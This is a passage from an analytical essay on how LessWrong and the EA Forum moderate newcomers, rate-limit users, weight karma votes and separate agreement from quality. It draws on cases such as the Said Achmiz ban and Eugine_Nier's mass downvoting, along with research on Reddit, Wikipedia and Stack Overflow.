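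The team invites people to search the page for good posts that it misjudged. Anyone who disagrees can write to the moderators, raise the matter in the monthly open thread or publish a post about moderation policy. The moderators promise to listen, but they don't promise to change their decisions. They think the arrangement should make newcomers less nervous, since a rejection with some feedback hurts less than downvotes from a crowd.

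One early reader of the list found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and someone who heard voices at night, and respected the moderators more after reading it. The reader was more interested in the borderline cases, and thought a beginner's question or an amateur story about AI might be welcome once a month but tiresome every day. If the moderators think the same way, a newcomer's chances depend partly on how many similar posts other people have submitted.

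An outsider could use the list of rejected posts to check the moderators' work. Independent readers could grade a random sample of these posts, mixed with accepted first posts, without knowing which were which. They could also compare how moderators treated similar posts, and test whether posts that contradict the majority view of AI risk are rejected more often than equally good posts that support it. If the readers found 10 worthwhile posts among 200 rejected ones, the true share in the whole list would probably be between 3% and 9%.

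Grading only the rejected posts would be a mistake, because it doesn't show what share of the good posts were rejected. In the first section's invented example, the strict moderators rejected 88 bad posts and 4 of the 10 good ones. Someone who read only those 92 posts would find that about 4% were good and might conclude that the moderators had done well, even though they had rejected 40% of the good submissions.

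The list leaves out people who never tried to post, such as a statistician who reads the guide, sees how much earlier discussion he is supposed to know, and publishes somewhere else. It also omits usernames, so it is hard to find out what happened to the people who did try. Some may have rewritten their posts and got in, and others may have given up on the site.

### Evidence from Reddit and Wikipedia

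Researchers can study people who stay silent by randomly varying what they see before they decide whether to write. J. Nathan Matias (2019) did this in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, posting an announcement of the forum's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13 million subscribers. In those discussions, newcomers were over 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and their participation rate was 70% higher on average. Matias had expected that visible rules might reassure people who stay away because they fear harassment.

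This suggests that LessWrong could lose little, and might gain, by showing its standards next to the box where newcomers write. However, almost anyone can follow a rule against jokes or insults once they have seen it, whereas "show good reasoning" is much harder to follow, and seeing it might discourage modest experts without deterring people who bluff.

Explaining removals also seems to help. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so LessWrong's standard messages may work about as well as personal ones. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, and moderators may explain removals more often to people who seem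 likely to improve.

In a related survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

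Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head moderator, is less hopeful about feedback. After spending many hundreds of hours giving it to individual users, he thinks it rarely improves their contributions much unless they are young or still learning English. Both conclusions could be right, since many Reddit removals are for simple problems, such as a missing label, that a user can fix in a minute.

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell from about 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 in 2013. Halfaker, Geiger, Morgan and colleagues trace much of the decline to how editors handled the site's earlier growth (*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, 2013). Editors had built partly automatic tools to remove vandalism quickly, and used them to reject a growing share of newcomers' good-faith edits. Newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay. Established editors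 also became more resistant to changing the site's written rules, especially when newer editors proposed the changes.

The study relies on historical records, so other causes may have contributed, such as a shortage of easy articles left to write. LessWrong's review is less abrupt than a one-click revert, but a rejected essay may have taken weeks to write, compared with perhaps a minute for a rejected edit.

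### Automatic rate limits

LessWrong's software still applies rate limits to authors who have passed review. These limits cap how often an account may post, based mainly on the user's total karma and "recent karma", which is the net score that other people have given the user's last 20 posts and comments. Most of the stricter limits also require a minimum number of different downvoters. These were the main limits as the moderators listed them in January 2025:

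| Trigger | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day and 2 posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | 1 comment a day and 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma of 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 post a week, and 1 comment every three days if total karma is 500 or less |
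| Recent karma of −60 or lower, at least 5 downvoters, total −1 or lower | 1 post every four weeks |
| Karma of −30 or lower on the past month's contributions, at least 5 downvoters, total −1 or lower | 1 comment a week |

A user can end a rate limit without an appeal by earning more karma, or by writing new comments until the downvoted ones are no longer among their last 20. The harshest comment limit counts only the past month, so a user under it can also wait. Moderators like this gradual approach because they find a ban harder to impose and much harder to reverse without a quarrel.

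Even the mildest limit could hinder the outsider, because it covers replies under his own post. If 15 readers ask about his reanalysis, he needs five days to answer them all, unless upvotes raise his karma above 5 first. The bluffer, who tells readers what they already believe, may pass that threshold within hours. Asking for an explanation is one of the better ways to expose a bluff, but it only works if honest authors are free to answer.

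One rate-limited user advised others, somewhat sarcastically, to use up their daily allowance on comments that nobody would vote on, because this pushes unpopular comments out of the count. The same user complained that a single opponent could trigger a limit with strong votes, which outweigh ordinary votes by an amount that grows with the voter's karma.

The requirement for several downvoters is meant to prevent this, but an active user usually has several already. In an example with invented numbers, someone's last 20 comments have a net score of 2, and four people have each downvoted one of them. An opponent then strongly downvotes two replies at 4 points each. The user's recent karma falls to −6, and they can write only one comment a day. The moderator who designed the limits accepted that this was a flaw and told an affected user that the system probably shouldn't have been limiting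 them.

The EA Forum later adopted the same automatic limits, partly because new users were posting a lot of poor AI-generated text. One member objected that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence unpopular views. The member suggested applying a limit only when about two thirds of the votes were negative, and having a moderator review any limit on a user with a good record. The member argued that such users should trigger the limits so rarely that the reviews would take little time.

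### Newcomers who say they were shut out

In August 2023 a newcomer complained on the EA Forum that LessWrong had refused to publish a proposal for measuring AI alignment. The newcomer was first told that the text was too simple and then, after adding detail, that it was too complex. A moderator finally said that they would not read it closely enough to judge it, and did not expect to approve any version as a first post. The newcomer tried the open thread instead, was banned, and concluded that LessWrong was an echo chamber.

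A reader of the rejected text found it scattered and very hard to follow, and the newcomer thanked them for saying so. Nothing in the account shows that the moderators objected to the text's conclusion. But they rejected the text without finding out whether it contained a good idea, as moderators with a queue of newcomers must often do, and they would probably have rejected a brilliant proposal that was written equally badly.

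In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, the moderators' general answer to such complaints is that people who blame downvotes on their opinions have usually argued badly or repeated old points without answering the standard replies. They say that well-argued dissent tends to do very well, and cite Paul Christiano's list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky's long critique of the institute Yudkowsky founded. Karnofsky's critique was for years the most upvoted post on the site.

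These examples show that LessWrong's readers can reward dissent, but both authors were well known to them, and an unknown statistician can't expect as much patience. The moderators also concede that weak posts tend to be somewhat upvoted if they agree with the consensus and downvoted if they don't. If so, two equally mediocre newcomers can end up with different rate limits because of their opinions. Most newcomers are mediocre at first, so this could affect who stays long enough to improve.

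A technical point can also look wrong to voters who lack the background to judge it. The designer of the rate limits had no simple fix for this. He called it a tricky problem because cranks also make technical-looking points and drive away people who do real work.

### The ban of Said Achmiz

LessWrong's best-known dispute over dissent concerns Said Achmiz, who had commented there since 2010 and built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site. He was known for asking authors to define their terms and give examples, and for telling them when he found the answers inadequate. In August 2025 Habryka banned him for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*.

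Habryka bases his case on a pattern in Achmiz's comments that isn't visible in any single one. In his account, Achmiz would ask a question that made the author look negligent, dismiss the reply, and then deny having implied any judgment of the author. Habryka guesses that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing one, so a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author, however good the author's work is. He argues that authors could not simply ignore Achmiz, because onlookers would take their silence to mean they had no answer.

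Habryka also draws on the economics of crime. If an offender gains *g* and has a probability *p* of being caught, a penalty deters the offence only if it is greater than *g*/*p*. Veiled aggression is hard to prove, so he thinks it should carry a heavier penalty than open insult. But that difficulty also makes moderators more likely to see veiled aggression where it doesn't exist, and a heavier penalty makes that mistake worse.

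The moderators had tried milder measures, warning Achmiz several times since about 2017 and limiting him in 2023 to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka says he spent around a hundred hours on the problem almost every year for seven years. He also says that Achmiz's work on related websites earned him more patience than another user would have had.

The longest reply came from Achmiz's friend Zack M. Davis (2026), whose *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* points out that none of the complaints Habryka reports is that Achmiz's criticisms were wrong. Readers benefit from knowing when an author can't define a term or give an example. Davis says of Achmiz that "Bluffing doesn't work on him," and Achmiz was doing roughly what *The Incomprehensibility Bluff* recommends.

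Davis also checked the claim that Achmiz had discouraged many leading authors. Habryka had named several, including the blogger Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any dealings with him, though he later added that he basically trusted Habryka's memory of an old conversation. Falkovich had written in 2018 that he came to like Achmiz's bluntness once he learned that it was deliberate. Other complaints are better supported. Duncan Sabien, a prolific author, said in 2023 that he had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth van Nostrand thought the site would be better without him.

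Habryka replied that he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen the effects himself. The disputed names therefore matter less, but outsiders have little to check except his judgment.

A more practical objection is that authors could already keep Achmiz off their posts. Users with 50 karma can ban someone from commenting on their personal blog posts, and users with 2,000 can do so on their front-page posts. Eight people had banned Achmiz. Habryka answers that Achmiz then attacked authors for using this power, which discouraged others from using it. Davis read those comments and thinks most were reasonable attempts to finish a discussion or reply to people who were still talking about him. The power also has a drawback, because an author who is bluffing can ban the one reader who keeps asking for an example.

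One critic who was not a friend of Achmiz predicted in a comment under the announcement that discouraging quick, low-effort criticism would reduce the amount of criticism without improving it. The critic argued that even a lazy objection shows that somebody read the post and found nothing worse. Habryka disagreed, saying that he and other frequent critics comment more when they don't expect to be dragged into such threads. Both predictions could in principle be tested, for example by counting substantive objections per post before and after August 2025, though other changes on the site would blur the comparison.

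Habryka made the decision alone. He considered appointing a panel of judges, but thought that good judges would be expensive and that people seldom do their best work on committees. Achmiz had two weeks to defend himself under the announcement. Otherwise, opponents of the ban can complain, leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure to replace Habryka.

Users also disagree about how freely they may argue over the decision. One user published a question, which had 48 karma at the time Habryka moved it, asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment under his announcement, to avoid repeating the same dispute. Davis's own 18,000-word critique did appear on LessWrong, so the moderators have not silenced the subject, but a moderator who decides where people may criticise his decisions has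 an obvious conflict of interest.

### Tone, quality and disagreement

Habryka says he tries to be more lenient with people who disagree with him than with people who agree, and to judge reasoning instead of conclusions. This is possible in easy cases. Anyone can see that a threat is out of order, or that a calm post contains an arithmetic error, whatever the writer believes about AI.

Judging newcomers by their reasoning is harder when the standards for good reasoning are also a community's habits. Habryka counts reluctance to speak in probabilities as a reason someone may not belong on LessWrong. A hospital statistician trained to report test results without attaching a personal probability to the conclusion might seem to reason badly, even though he has only learned a different convention. A moderator who rejected him in good faith for his method could still leave the site with fewer people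 who disagree with its prevailing views.

Tone is also hard to isolate. In his guidance after the ban, Habryka says that users are partly responsible for the subtext others regularly find in their comments, and that moderators must sometimes act on it without being able to explain which words produced it. Davis objects that this leaves critics no safe way to speak, since Habryka had also threatened to ban people for open scorn. The two rules are compatible if the moderators forbid contempt, whether open or veiled. A critic can obey them by being friendlier, but one who thinks an argument is worthless may have to hide that opinion.

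How readers interpret a writer's tone also depends partly on what they already believe about the writer. Falkovich's view of Achmiz changed when he learned why Achmiz wrote as he did, although the comments were the same. Vaniver, a member of Lightcone's board who weakly supported the ban, thought that Achmiz's reputation had made people read his later comments less charitably, because they saw his name first. Vaniver also wanted moderators to remember that Achmiz annoyed some authors because he had found the flaw in their argument.

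Moderators could test how well they separate a comment's tone from its correctness and from the side it supports. They could remove the names from old comments and have one group of readers rate the tone while people who know the subject judge whether each criticism is correct. They could also rewrite some comments to make the same argument in the same manner for the opposite side, and see whether moderators still make the same decision. Much of the material is already available on LessWrong, where the comments and many of the rejected posts are public.

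## Karma: how votes are weighted and what they reward

Once a post passes moderation, readers' votes largely decide how many other people see it. LessWrong and the EA Forum are unusual in that a long-standing user's vote can count several times as much as a newcomer's.

### What a vote is worth

Readers can vote each post or comment up or down. LessWrong asks them to upvote what they want to see more of, downvote what they want to see less of, and judge the contribution instead of the person. Comments also have agreement votes, which don't affect karma.

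One click casts an ordinary vote, worth 1 point, or 2 points if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, whose value depends on the voter's karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* list the same thresholds:

| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
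| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The scale is roughly logarithmic. Beyond the first few steps, each extra point usually takes about twice as much karma as the one before, so very few people get near the top. But the lower steps are easy to reach, and a regular with 1,000 karma already has a strong vote that counts as much as six new users' votes.

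A new post automatically starts with its author's strong upvote, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points and a newcomer's starts at 1. Comments also started with a strong upvote until LessWrong switched them to an ordinary one in *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018). Before the change, one user had complained that a typical comment's score depended more on who wrote it than on what anyone else thought of it. On the EA Forum, one user found that a post they had co-written started at 8 or 9 points, because the software had cast a strong upvote on behalf of each author.

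### From score to rank

LessWrong sorts recent posts with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a news site for programmers. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), the formula there was

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties.

LessWrong may use different exponents, but there too, points raise a post's rank and age lowers it. Because the exponent on age is larger, every post eventually sinks. With the Hacker News numbers, a 22-hour-old post needs 191 points to rank equally with a 10-hour-old post that has 41. Votes in the first few hours therefore matter much more than votes the next day, when most readers may no longer see the post.

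LessWrong has since changed what most logged-in users see. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a front page on which half the posts come from this formula and half from a commercial recommendation engine that picks posts for each reader from the site's whole archive. The team made the change because the formula rarely showed anything older than a week or two. The site also gives extra points to posts on rationality and how the world works, so that posts about AI don't crowd them out.

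### Thirty votes against four

The effect of weighting is clearest when newcomers and regulars disagree about a post. Suppose the outsider, the hospital statistician, posts his reanalysis on the EA Forum. Thirty of his colleagues open accounts and upvote it, which with his own vote gives it 31 points. Four regulars with more than 10,000 karma each think it is badly wrong and strongly downvote it, taking off 36 points. The post now has −5 points, although 30 of the 34 other voters upvoted it.

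A list that a commenter copied into *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* includes four accounts with more than 10,000 karma. Under the plan CEA published in 2018, a post with negative karma would disappear from the EA Forum's front page, and at −5 it would also disappear from the default list of all posts.

Ordinary downvotes from the four regulars would have taken off only 8 points, leaving the post at 23. So the result depends on how willing people are to hold the button down for a strong vote. Strong votes would not have helped the thirty colleagues, because a strong vote from an account with no karma is worth 1 point, the same as an ordinary one.

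There is a reasonable case for letting the four regulars win. Weighting is meant to guard against thirty people signing up on the same afternoon to support a friend, and the software cannot distinguish them from thirty statisticians who came across the post and found it convincing.

### The case for weighting

LessWrong says it weights votes because members whom other users have come to trust should count for more than people who have just registered. One LessWrong user recalls that the developers also wanted to stop bursts of new users from swamping the site's culture. A developer who worked on the system thinks it has helped more than anything else he built for LessWrong, though he calls it messy. He points out that the top posts in a specialised Reddit forum are often those that happened to attract a crowd from elsewhere, and may have little to do with the forum's subject.

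Defenders on the EA Forum add that voting reduces the moderators' work, since experienced users can push a bad post down within minutes. A critic replied that a Reddit forum about spreadsheets, with about three times as much activity, manages with volunteer moderators. Another user answered that the EA Forum also has to handle sudden crises, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism.

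When users objected to the plan in 2018, CEA's team argued that weighting would make little difference. Their model assumes that each level of vote strength has half as many users as the level below. Half of all users then have a strong vote worth 1 point, a quarter have one worth 2, an eighth have one worth 3, and so on, which gives an average of

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

Even if users are active in proportion to their vote strength, the average strong vote cast is worth only 3 points. A few newer users could easily outvote a veteran they disagree with.

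The model was right that voting power grows slowly at the top. CEA said the leading users had about 5,000 karma in 2018, and one user on the later list has 16,729. On the current scale, that more than threefold increase adds one point to a strong vote. But the average is a poor guide to any particular post. A technical comment deep in a thread may have five voters, and if one of them casts a strong vote worth 8, that person largely decides its score.

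### The groupthink objection

In April 2025 Henry Howard asked EA Forum users whether vote power should rise with karma. Howard's *Poll* (2025) describes the main worry, that people who hold the dominant views receive more karma, and their strengthened votes then bring more karma to others who share those views. In this account, dissenters see their comments hidden and stop writing. Users placed themselves on a scale, and those who explained their answers ranged from 90% agreement with weighted votes to 90% disagreement.

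One respondent illustrated the feedback loop with two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. With equal votes, the larger faction's comments score about twice as high. If vote power rose in direct proportion to karma, each of its members would soon have twice the voting power, and their comments would score four times as high, then eight, then sixteen.

On the actual scale, the feedback loop soon levels off. Suppose everyone casts strong votes, and members of the larger faction have 5,000 karma each while members of the smaller one have 2,500. Their strong votes are worth 8 and 7 points respectively. A comment from the larger faction then gets 67 × 8 = 536 points and one from the smaller faction gets 33 × 7 = 231, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 2. The wider ratio increases the gap in karma, but that adds only a fraction of a point to vote strength, so the ratio settles at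 about 2.4.

In this example, simple majority voting does far more damage than weighting. If both factions also downvote each other, every comment from the smaller one ends up far below zero, even when all votes count equally (33 − 67 = −34). Weighting matters more when experienced users and newcomers disagree, because a small group of veterans can overrule a larger group of newcomers who may have new information.

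Whether that happens depends on how similar the veterans' views are. One defender of weighting noted that the EA Forum's highest-karma users included people who worked for CEA or its main funder, but also Oliver Habryka, one of the sharpest critics of both. They suggested checking whether the most upvoted posts match the opinions of the users with the most karma. Others said that well-argued unpopular posts still do well, and that they would expect clearer signs of entrenchment after so many years. A user who had largely left the forum replied that people driven away by the system don't stay to answer polls about it.

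The same user described a more personal incentive. After he argued against claims of inherited racial differences, someone downvoted his older posts, which also weakened his vote. Weighted voting means that an opponent who does this can reduce a person's say in later disputes as well as lower their score.

### Quantity, restraint and inflation

Karma is a running total, so it rewards people who write a lot. A hypothetical user who writes ten excellent posts that earn 200 points each would have 2,000 karma and a strong vote worth 6, while one who writes a thousand decent comments that earn 5 points each would have 5,000 karma and a strong vote worth 8. One LessWrong user reported collecting about 10,000 karma in three and a half years, almost entirely from comments, and said it wasn't hard. An EA Forum user objected to having about three and a half times the weight of a successful academic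 who had less time to post. The specialist among the four strangers has a job and so would be in the academic's position.

Strong votes also favour people who use them freely. Many veterans hold back. One whose strong vote was worth 10 points hardly ever used it on comments, since most comments score between 0 and 10. Another LessWrong user found that at most 2% of their votes on comments over six weeks had been strong. But neither site limits how often people may cast strong votes, so less scrupulous users gain influence at the expense of more considerate ones. The post calling for the EA Forum to eliminate or adjust strong upvotes makes this argument. The woman who wrote it had noticed that she stated her opinions less forcefully than many of her male friends did, even when she was equally certain. She expected some people to strongly upvote everything they wrote while others thought this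 impolite.

Several proposals would keep the weighting but reduce it. Nick Laing, responding to *Poll*, thought a maximum of 4 or 5 points per vote might be enough. Another respondent wanted at most a third of the votes on each side to count as strong. In their example, three users strongly downvote a comment, for −9, −8 and −7 points, and nine users upvote it for 2 points each. The comment's score is −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. Under the proposed rule, only one of the downvotes would count as strong, and the score would be 18 − 9 − 2 − 2 = +5. *Eigenkarma trust at scale* describes a prototype of a more radical alternative, which lets each reader decide whose votes count.

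Karma also loses value over time. As a forum grows, more people vote on each post, and as its members gain karma, their votes get stronger. *Sort forum posts by*, a proposal for the EA Forum, points out that newer posts therefore outscore older ones of similar quality, so a list of the highest-scoring posts favours recent ones. The forum later offered a ranking adjusted for this inflation. Inflation could easily mislead a reader who takes a score of 150 today to mean what it meant in 2018, but it doesn't affect comparisons between posts from the same week.

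### How early votes influence later ones

Voters can see a comment's current score before they vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured how much this affects them by giving randomly chosen new comments on a social news site an extra upvote or downvote and comparing them with comments they left alone. Random assignment matters because a comment with early upvotes and a high final score may simply be good.

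One planted upvote made the next positive vote 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. Planted downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users followed them, but others corrected what looked like an unfair score, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. The researchers also tested whether a planted upvote merely attracted more generous voters. They found little sign of that and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy.

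Gwern had tried something similar on LessWrong in 2012, described in *LW anchoring experiment*, using a comment instead of a vote. After a post went up, Gwern or another volunteer author tossed a coin and used a second account to write either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "not very interesting". A month later, the eight posts with a positive first comment averaged 44 points and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Without one very popular post, the positive group averages 33. With only 17 posts, either difference could easily be chance. Readers did score the comments themselves differently, with the unfounded criticism averaging about −6 points and the equally unfounded praise about zero.

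The 2013 result could matter more on a small forum. Muchnik and colleagues planted a single vote, whereas one veteran on LessWrong can add 9 points to a comment that would otherwise have had 5. Votes there also determine where a post appears, so an early upvote brings more readers as well as a better first impression. In the experiment, users could correct unfair downvotes only because they saw the comments. On the EA Forum, one ordinary downvote from someone with 1,000 karma can push a post that starts at 1 point below zero and off the front page, where few people may see it and upvote it.

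However, the experiment is more than a decade old, and its subjects were users of a general news site. LessWrong's readers know about herding, and some deliberately vote against it. One commenter on *LW Update 2018-07-01* votes to move a comment towards the score they think it should have, and might strongly downvote a decent comment with a score of 18 because 10 seems about right. Voting this way limits runaway scores, but it also means a downvote may come from someone who liked the comment.

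A developer on the EA Forum considered two ways to make early votes matter less. The developer thought hiding the scores of new posts was unlikely to help much, since a post mainly needs enough views before it drops off the front page. The developer preferred to randomize the order of posts slightly for each user, so that every new post gets a fair number of readers. This would help an unknown author whose first two readers happen to dislike the post, but everyone would have to read a few more bad posts.

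### The mass downvoting of Eugine_Nier

LessWrong's worst case of vote manipulation began before votes had different weights. In 2014 several users noticed that someone was going through their old comments and downvoting every one, about ten a day. The voter was Eugine_Nier, who targeted people who disagreed with him about politics. A moderator banned him that July.

The old rules gave each user four downvotes for every point of karma. According to other users, Eugine_Nier collected karma by posting popular quotations in a monthly thread for them. After he was banned, he kept returning under new names, including Azathoth123, Voiceofra and The_Lion. He also ran sockpuppets (extra accounts that passed for other people), which he used mostly to upvote his own comments. One user believed that more than 20 people had tried to downvote one of his posts, which still ended at about +20.

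New users took the downvotes for the verdict of the whole community, since a score doesn't show how many people cast the votes. Regulars learned to avoid political subjects. Dentin (2016), in the August post *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin?*, described logging in to find a karma of −15, apparently for having commented in a thread started by Elo, one of Eugine_Nier's targets. Four comments there stood at −10 each. Dentin, who had taken years to collect a modest amount of karma, threatened to leave.

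That December, LessWrong turned off downvoting for everyone. In *Downvotes temporarily disabled*, Vaniver (2016) called this a stopgap until administrators could see who was voting on comments. The software was so hard to modify that even simple fixes took months. Users asked why the site didn't raise the karma needed to downvote from 10 to 100 or 1,000. Vaniver replied that Eugine_Nier might still have twenty accounts above the threshold, and that a very high threshold would leave perhaps 50 people able to downvote and 5,000 able to upvote.

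Weighted votes, which arrived with the rebuilt site, partly limit what a group of new accounts can do. Twenty new accounts have 20 points between them, so three users with 10,000 karma each can outvote them with a combined 27. But the new accounts can also raise one another's karma. If each of the twenty writes a comment and the other nineteen strongly upvote it, every account has 19 karma and a strong vote worth 2. If they do the same with three more comments each, every account has 133 karma and a strong vote worth 3, so the group can cast 60 points on a target.

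Vote weighting therefore needs other safeguards. Since moderators now read every newcomer's first contribution, someone with twenty sockpuppets needs twenty acceptable comments. Writing them would have been tedious in 2016, but a language model can produce them in minutes, so the site also depends on detecting abuse. LessWrong forbids mass voting and voting with sockpuppets, and its moderators can stop a user from voting and reverse votes already cast. They rarely look at individual voting records, and usually only one of them does so, because people vote more honestly when they don't expect to justify their votes. Limiting these checks also makes it harder to catch someone who downvotes an opponent's posts one at a time.

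### Stack Exchange: powers instead of heavier votes

On Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange network's question-and-answer site for programmers, everyone's vote counts the same, but users have to earn the right to vote. Under the site's long-standing rules, an upvote gives the author 10 points of reputation. A user needs 15 points to vote up, 125 to vote down, 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review and 3,000 to help close a question. A user who downvotes an answer loses a point, so a campaign like Eugine_Nier's would reduce the voter's own reputation.

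Under these rules, the outsider's thirty colleagues couldn't have voted for him on the day they joined, but the four regulars would also have had only four votes. Stack Overflow keeps new accounts from voting without making a veteran's vote count nine times. However, its veterans have more direct power over which questions stay open and how posts are worded.

People also game this system. The first correct answer usually collects the most votes, which encourages users to post something short and improve it later. Someone with two accounts can ask a question from one and accept the other's answer, which earns 15 points, enough to gain the right to upvote. In a study of reputation gaming on Stack Overflow, Iren Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe voting rings whose members repeatedly upvote one another. They wrote software to find isolated groups of this kind and sudden jumps in reputation.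 Well over half of the users it flagged had at some point lost reputation through the site's own corrections.

On Stack Overflow, reputation has at least some connection to what works, because programmers can run the code in a highly rated answer. If it fails, readers soon complain and downvote the answer. No voting rule could give a forum about AI risk this advantage.

### Does karma track quality?

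In the EA Forum's Decade Review, users scored old posts by how valuable they had turned out to be. *Karma Police* compares the top 150 posts in that review with the top 371 by inflation-adjusted karma, and finds a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. Over half of the 150 weren't among the 371.

The author considers this a passing grade, which seems fair, though the figure is rough because it depends on the author's choice to give every missing post a rank of 1,000. More importantly, the same community produced both rankings. If its members shared a mistaken view, they could have upvoted a post for expressing it and praised the post for the same reason years later. The comparison shows that karma partly predicts what members will value in hindsight, but not whether they value a post because it is good or because it agrees with them.

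The evidence that karma favours some subjects is clearer. Two members of CEA's online team found that all ten of the highest-scoring EA Forum posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. They think this is because people interested in global health, animals and AI all belong to the community and have opinions about it, while only a few can judge a technical post on any one of those subjects. For example, a technical post read by 40 specialists who all upvote it would get 40 points, while a post about a scandal with 240 upvotes and 160 downvotes would get 80.

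The team worried that authors would learn from this to write about the community, and that visitors would get a false idea of what the forum was for. CEA responded by ranking community posts lower, and later gave them their own section. One reader, however, liked that a high score reliably pointed to something interesting and easy to follow. The reader thought that bad posts rarely get high karma, but that good ones often get too little because they are too specialised or few people happened to see them.

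LessWrong's experience with its recommendation engine is less encouraging about the quality of popular posts. In early tests, the engine got readers to click 20% to 30% more often, mostly by showing them posts with provocative titles. The developers hoped that votes would separate those posts from better ones, but people voted on them at least as much as on anything else. The team eventually required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, accepted fewer clicks, and judged the recommendations partly by looking through them.

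Of the four strangers, the specialist probably gets fewer votes than she deserves, because few readers can follow how she tested the model. Readers can easily vote on the bluffer's familiar argument at once, and his early upvotes may bring more. The automated account can do well too, as the AI accounts in the Zurich experiment did on Reddit. On LessWrong, its karma would also give its votes more weight. If the outsider's post falls to −5, he can't tell whether readers found an error in his reanalysis or just disliked his conclusion.

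## Votes that separate agreement from quality

LessWrong and the EA Forum let readers vote twice on a comment, once on its quality and once on whether they agree, to keep popular opinions from passing for good arguments. Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, uses a single rating but favors notes approved by people who usually disagree with each other. EigenKarma, a prototype built by volunteers in the AI alignment community, uses each reader's past upvotes to determine whose votes count for that reader.

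### Two votes on each comment

LessWrong's team first tried a more elaborate system. In *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), readers could score each comment for "truth", "aim", "clarity" and "seeking", and add emoji. One reader almost hated it, because voting and reading both took longer and they learned little from it. The team settled on a single extra vote, which it switched on for all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. The EA Forum adopted the same system about two months later.

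The karma vote is for showing whether a reader wants to see more comments like this one, and the agreement vote is for showing whether they think the comment is right. Only the karma vote affects the author's karma and the comment's place in the thread.

Readers can also cast one vote without the other. If the specialist explains how her tests work, a reader who can't judge whether she is right can still upvote the explanation without voting on agreement. Under the old system, that upvote would have looked like an endorsement.

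The change was mainly meant to protect people who argue well for unpopular conclusions. One EA Forum user was tired of losing karma for giving useful information that supported an argument most people rejected. Another said he couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something and still wanting others to see it. Readers promptly upvoted his comment and marked that they disagreed with it. One explained that he had made a sensible argument for a position they didn't hold.

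Both sites introduced agreement votes for comments only, so the outsider's post would still have a single, ambiguous score. He could restate his main claim in a comment underneath. If that comment reached +12 karma and −15 agreement, he would know that readers found it worth their time but weren't persuaded.

### What users disliked about it

A comment often makes several claims, and a disagreement vote doesn't show which one the reader rejects. One LessWrong user tried to get around this by posting each claim as a separate reply for people to vote on. Others found it tiring to make two voting decisions per comment, or worried that readers would click "disagree" instead of writing down what was wrong. That would make bluffers harder to catch, because readers who only click don't ask the author for an example.

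One prolific commenter found the two scores discouraging. When he saw +8 on one and −9 on the other, he couldn't tell what people thought of him, and he wanted to give up and go somewhere clearer. He wanted readers to judge whether a comment was true or false instead, because he expected "agree" to encourage them to vote for their side. A member of LessWrong's team replied that he saw little difference between the two wordings.

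Letting agreement affect the ranking can also make sense. Someone who asks a factual question wants the right answer at the top, and readers' agreement is some evidence of which answer that is. In an open-ended argument, the same rule would bury the best objections to the majority view. LessWrong uses one ranking rule for both factual questions and open-ended arguments.

The displayed score can also mislead. Agreement votes have used the same weights as karma votes, so a large number may come from a few veterans. The GreaterWrong version of LessWrong shows how many people voted each way, and in one example it showed ten people agreeing and one disagreeing where LessWrong showed a score of 19. Authors don't automatically agree with their own comments, so one or two disagreement votes can make a score negative. A user in the *EA Forum feature suggestion thread* said that a discussion full of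 negative agreement scores looked to them like a consensus, even when only two people had disagreed.

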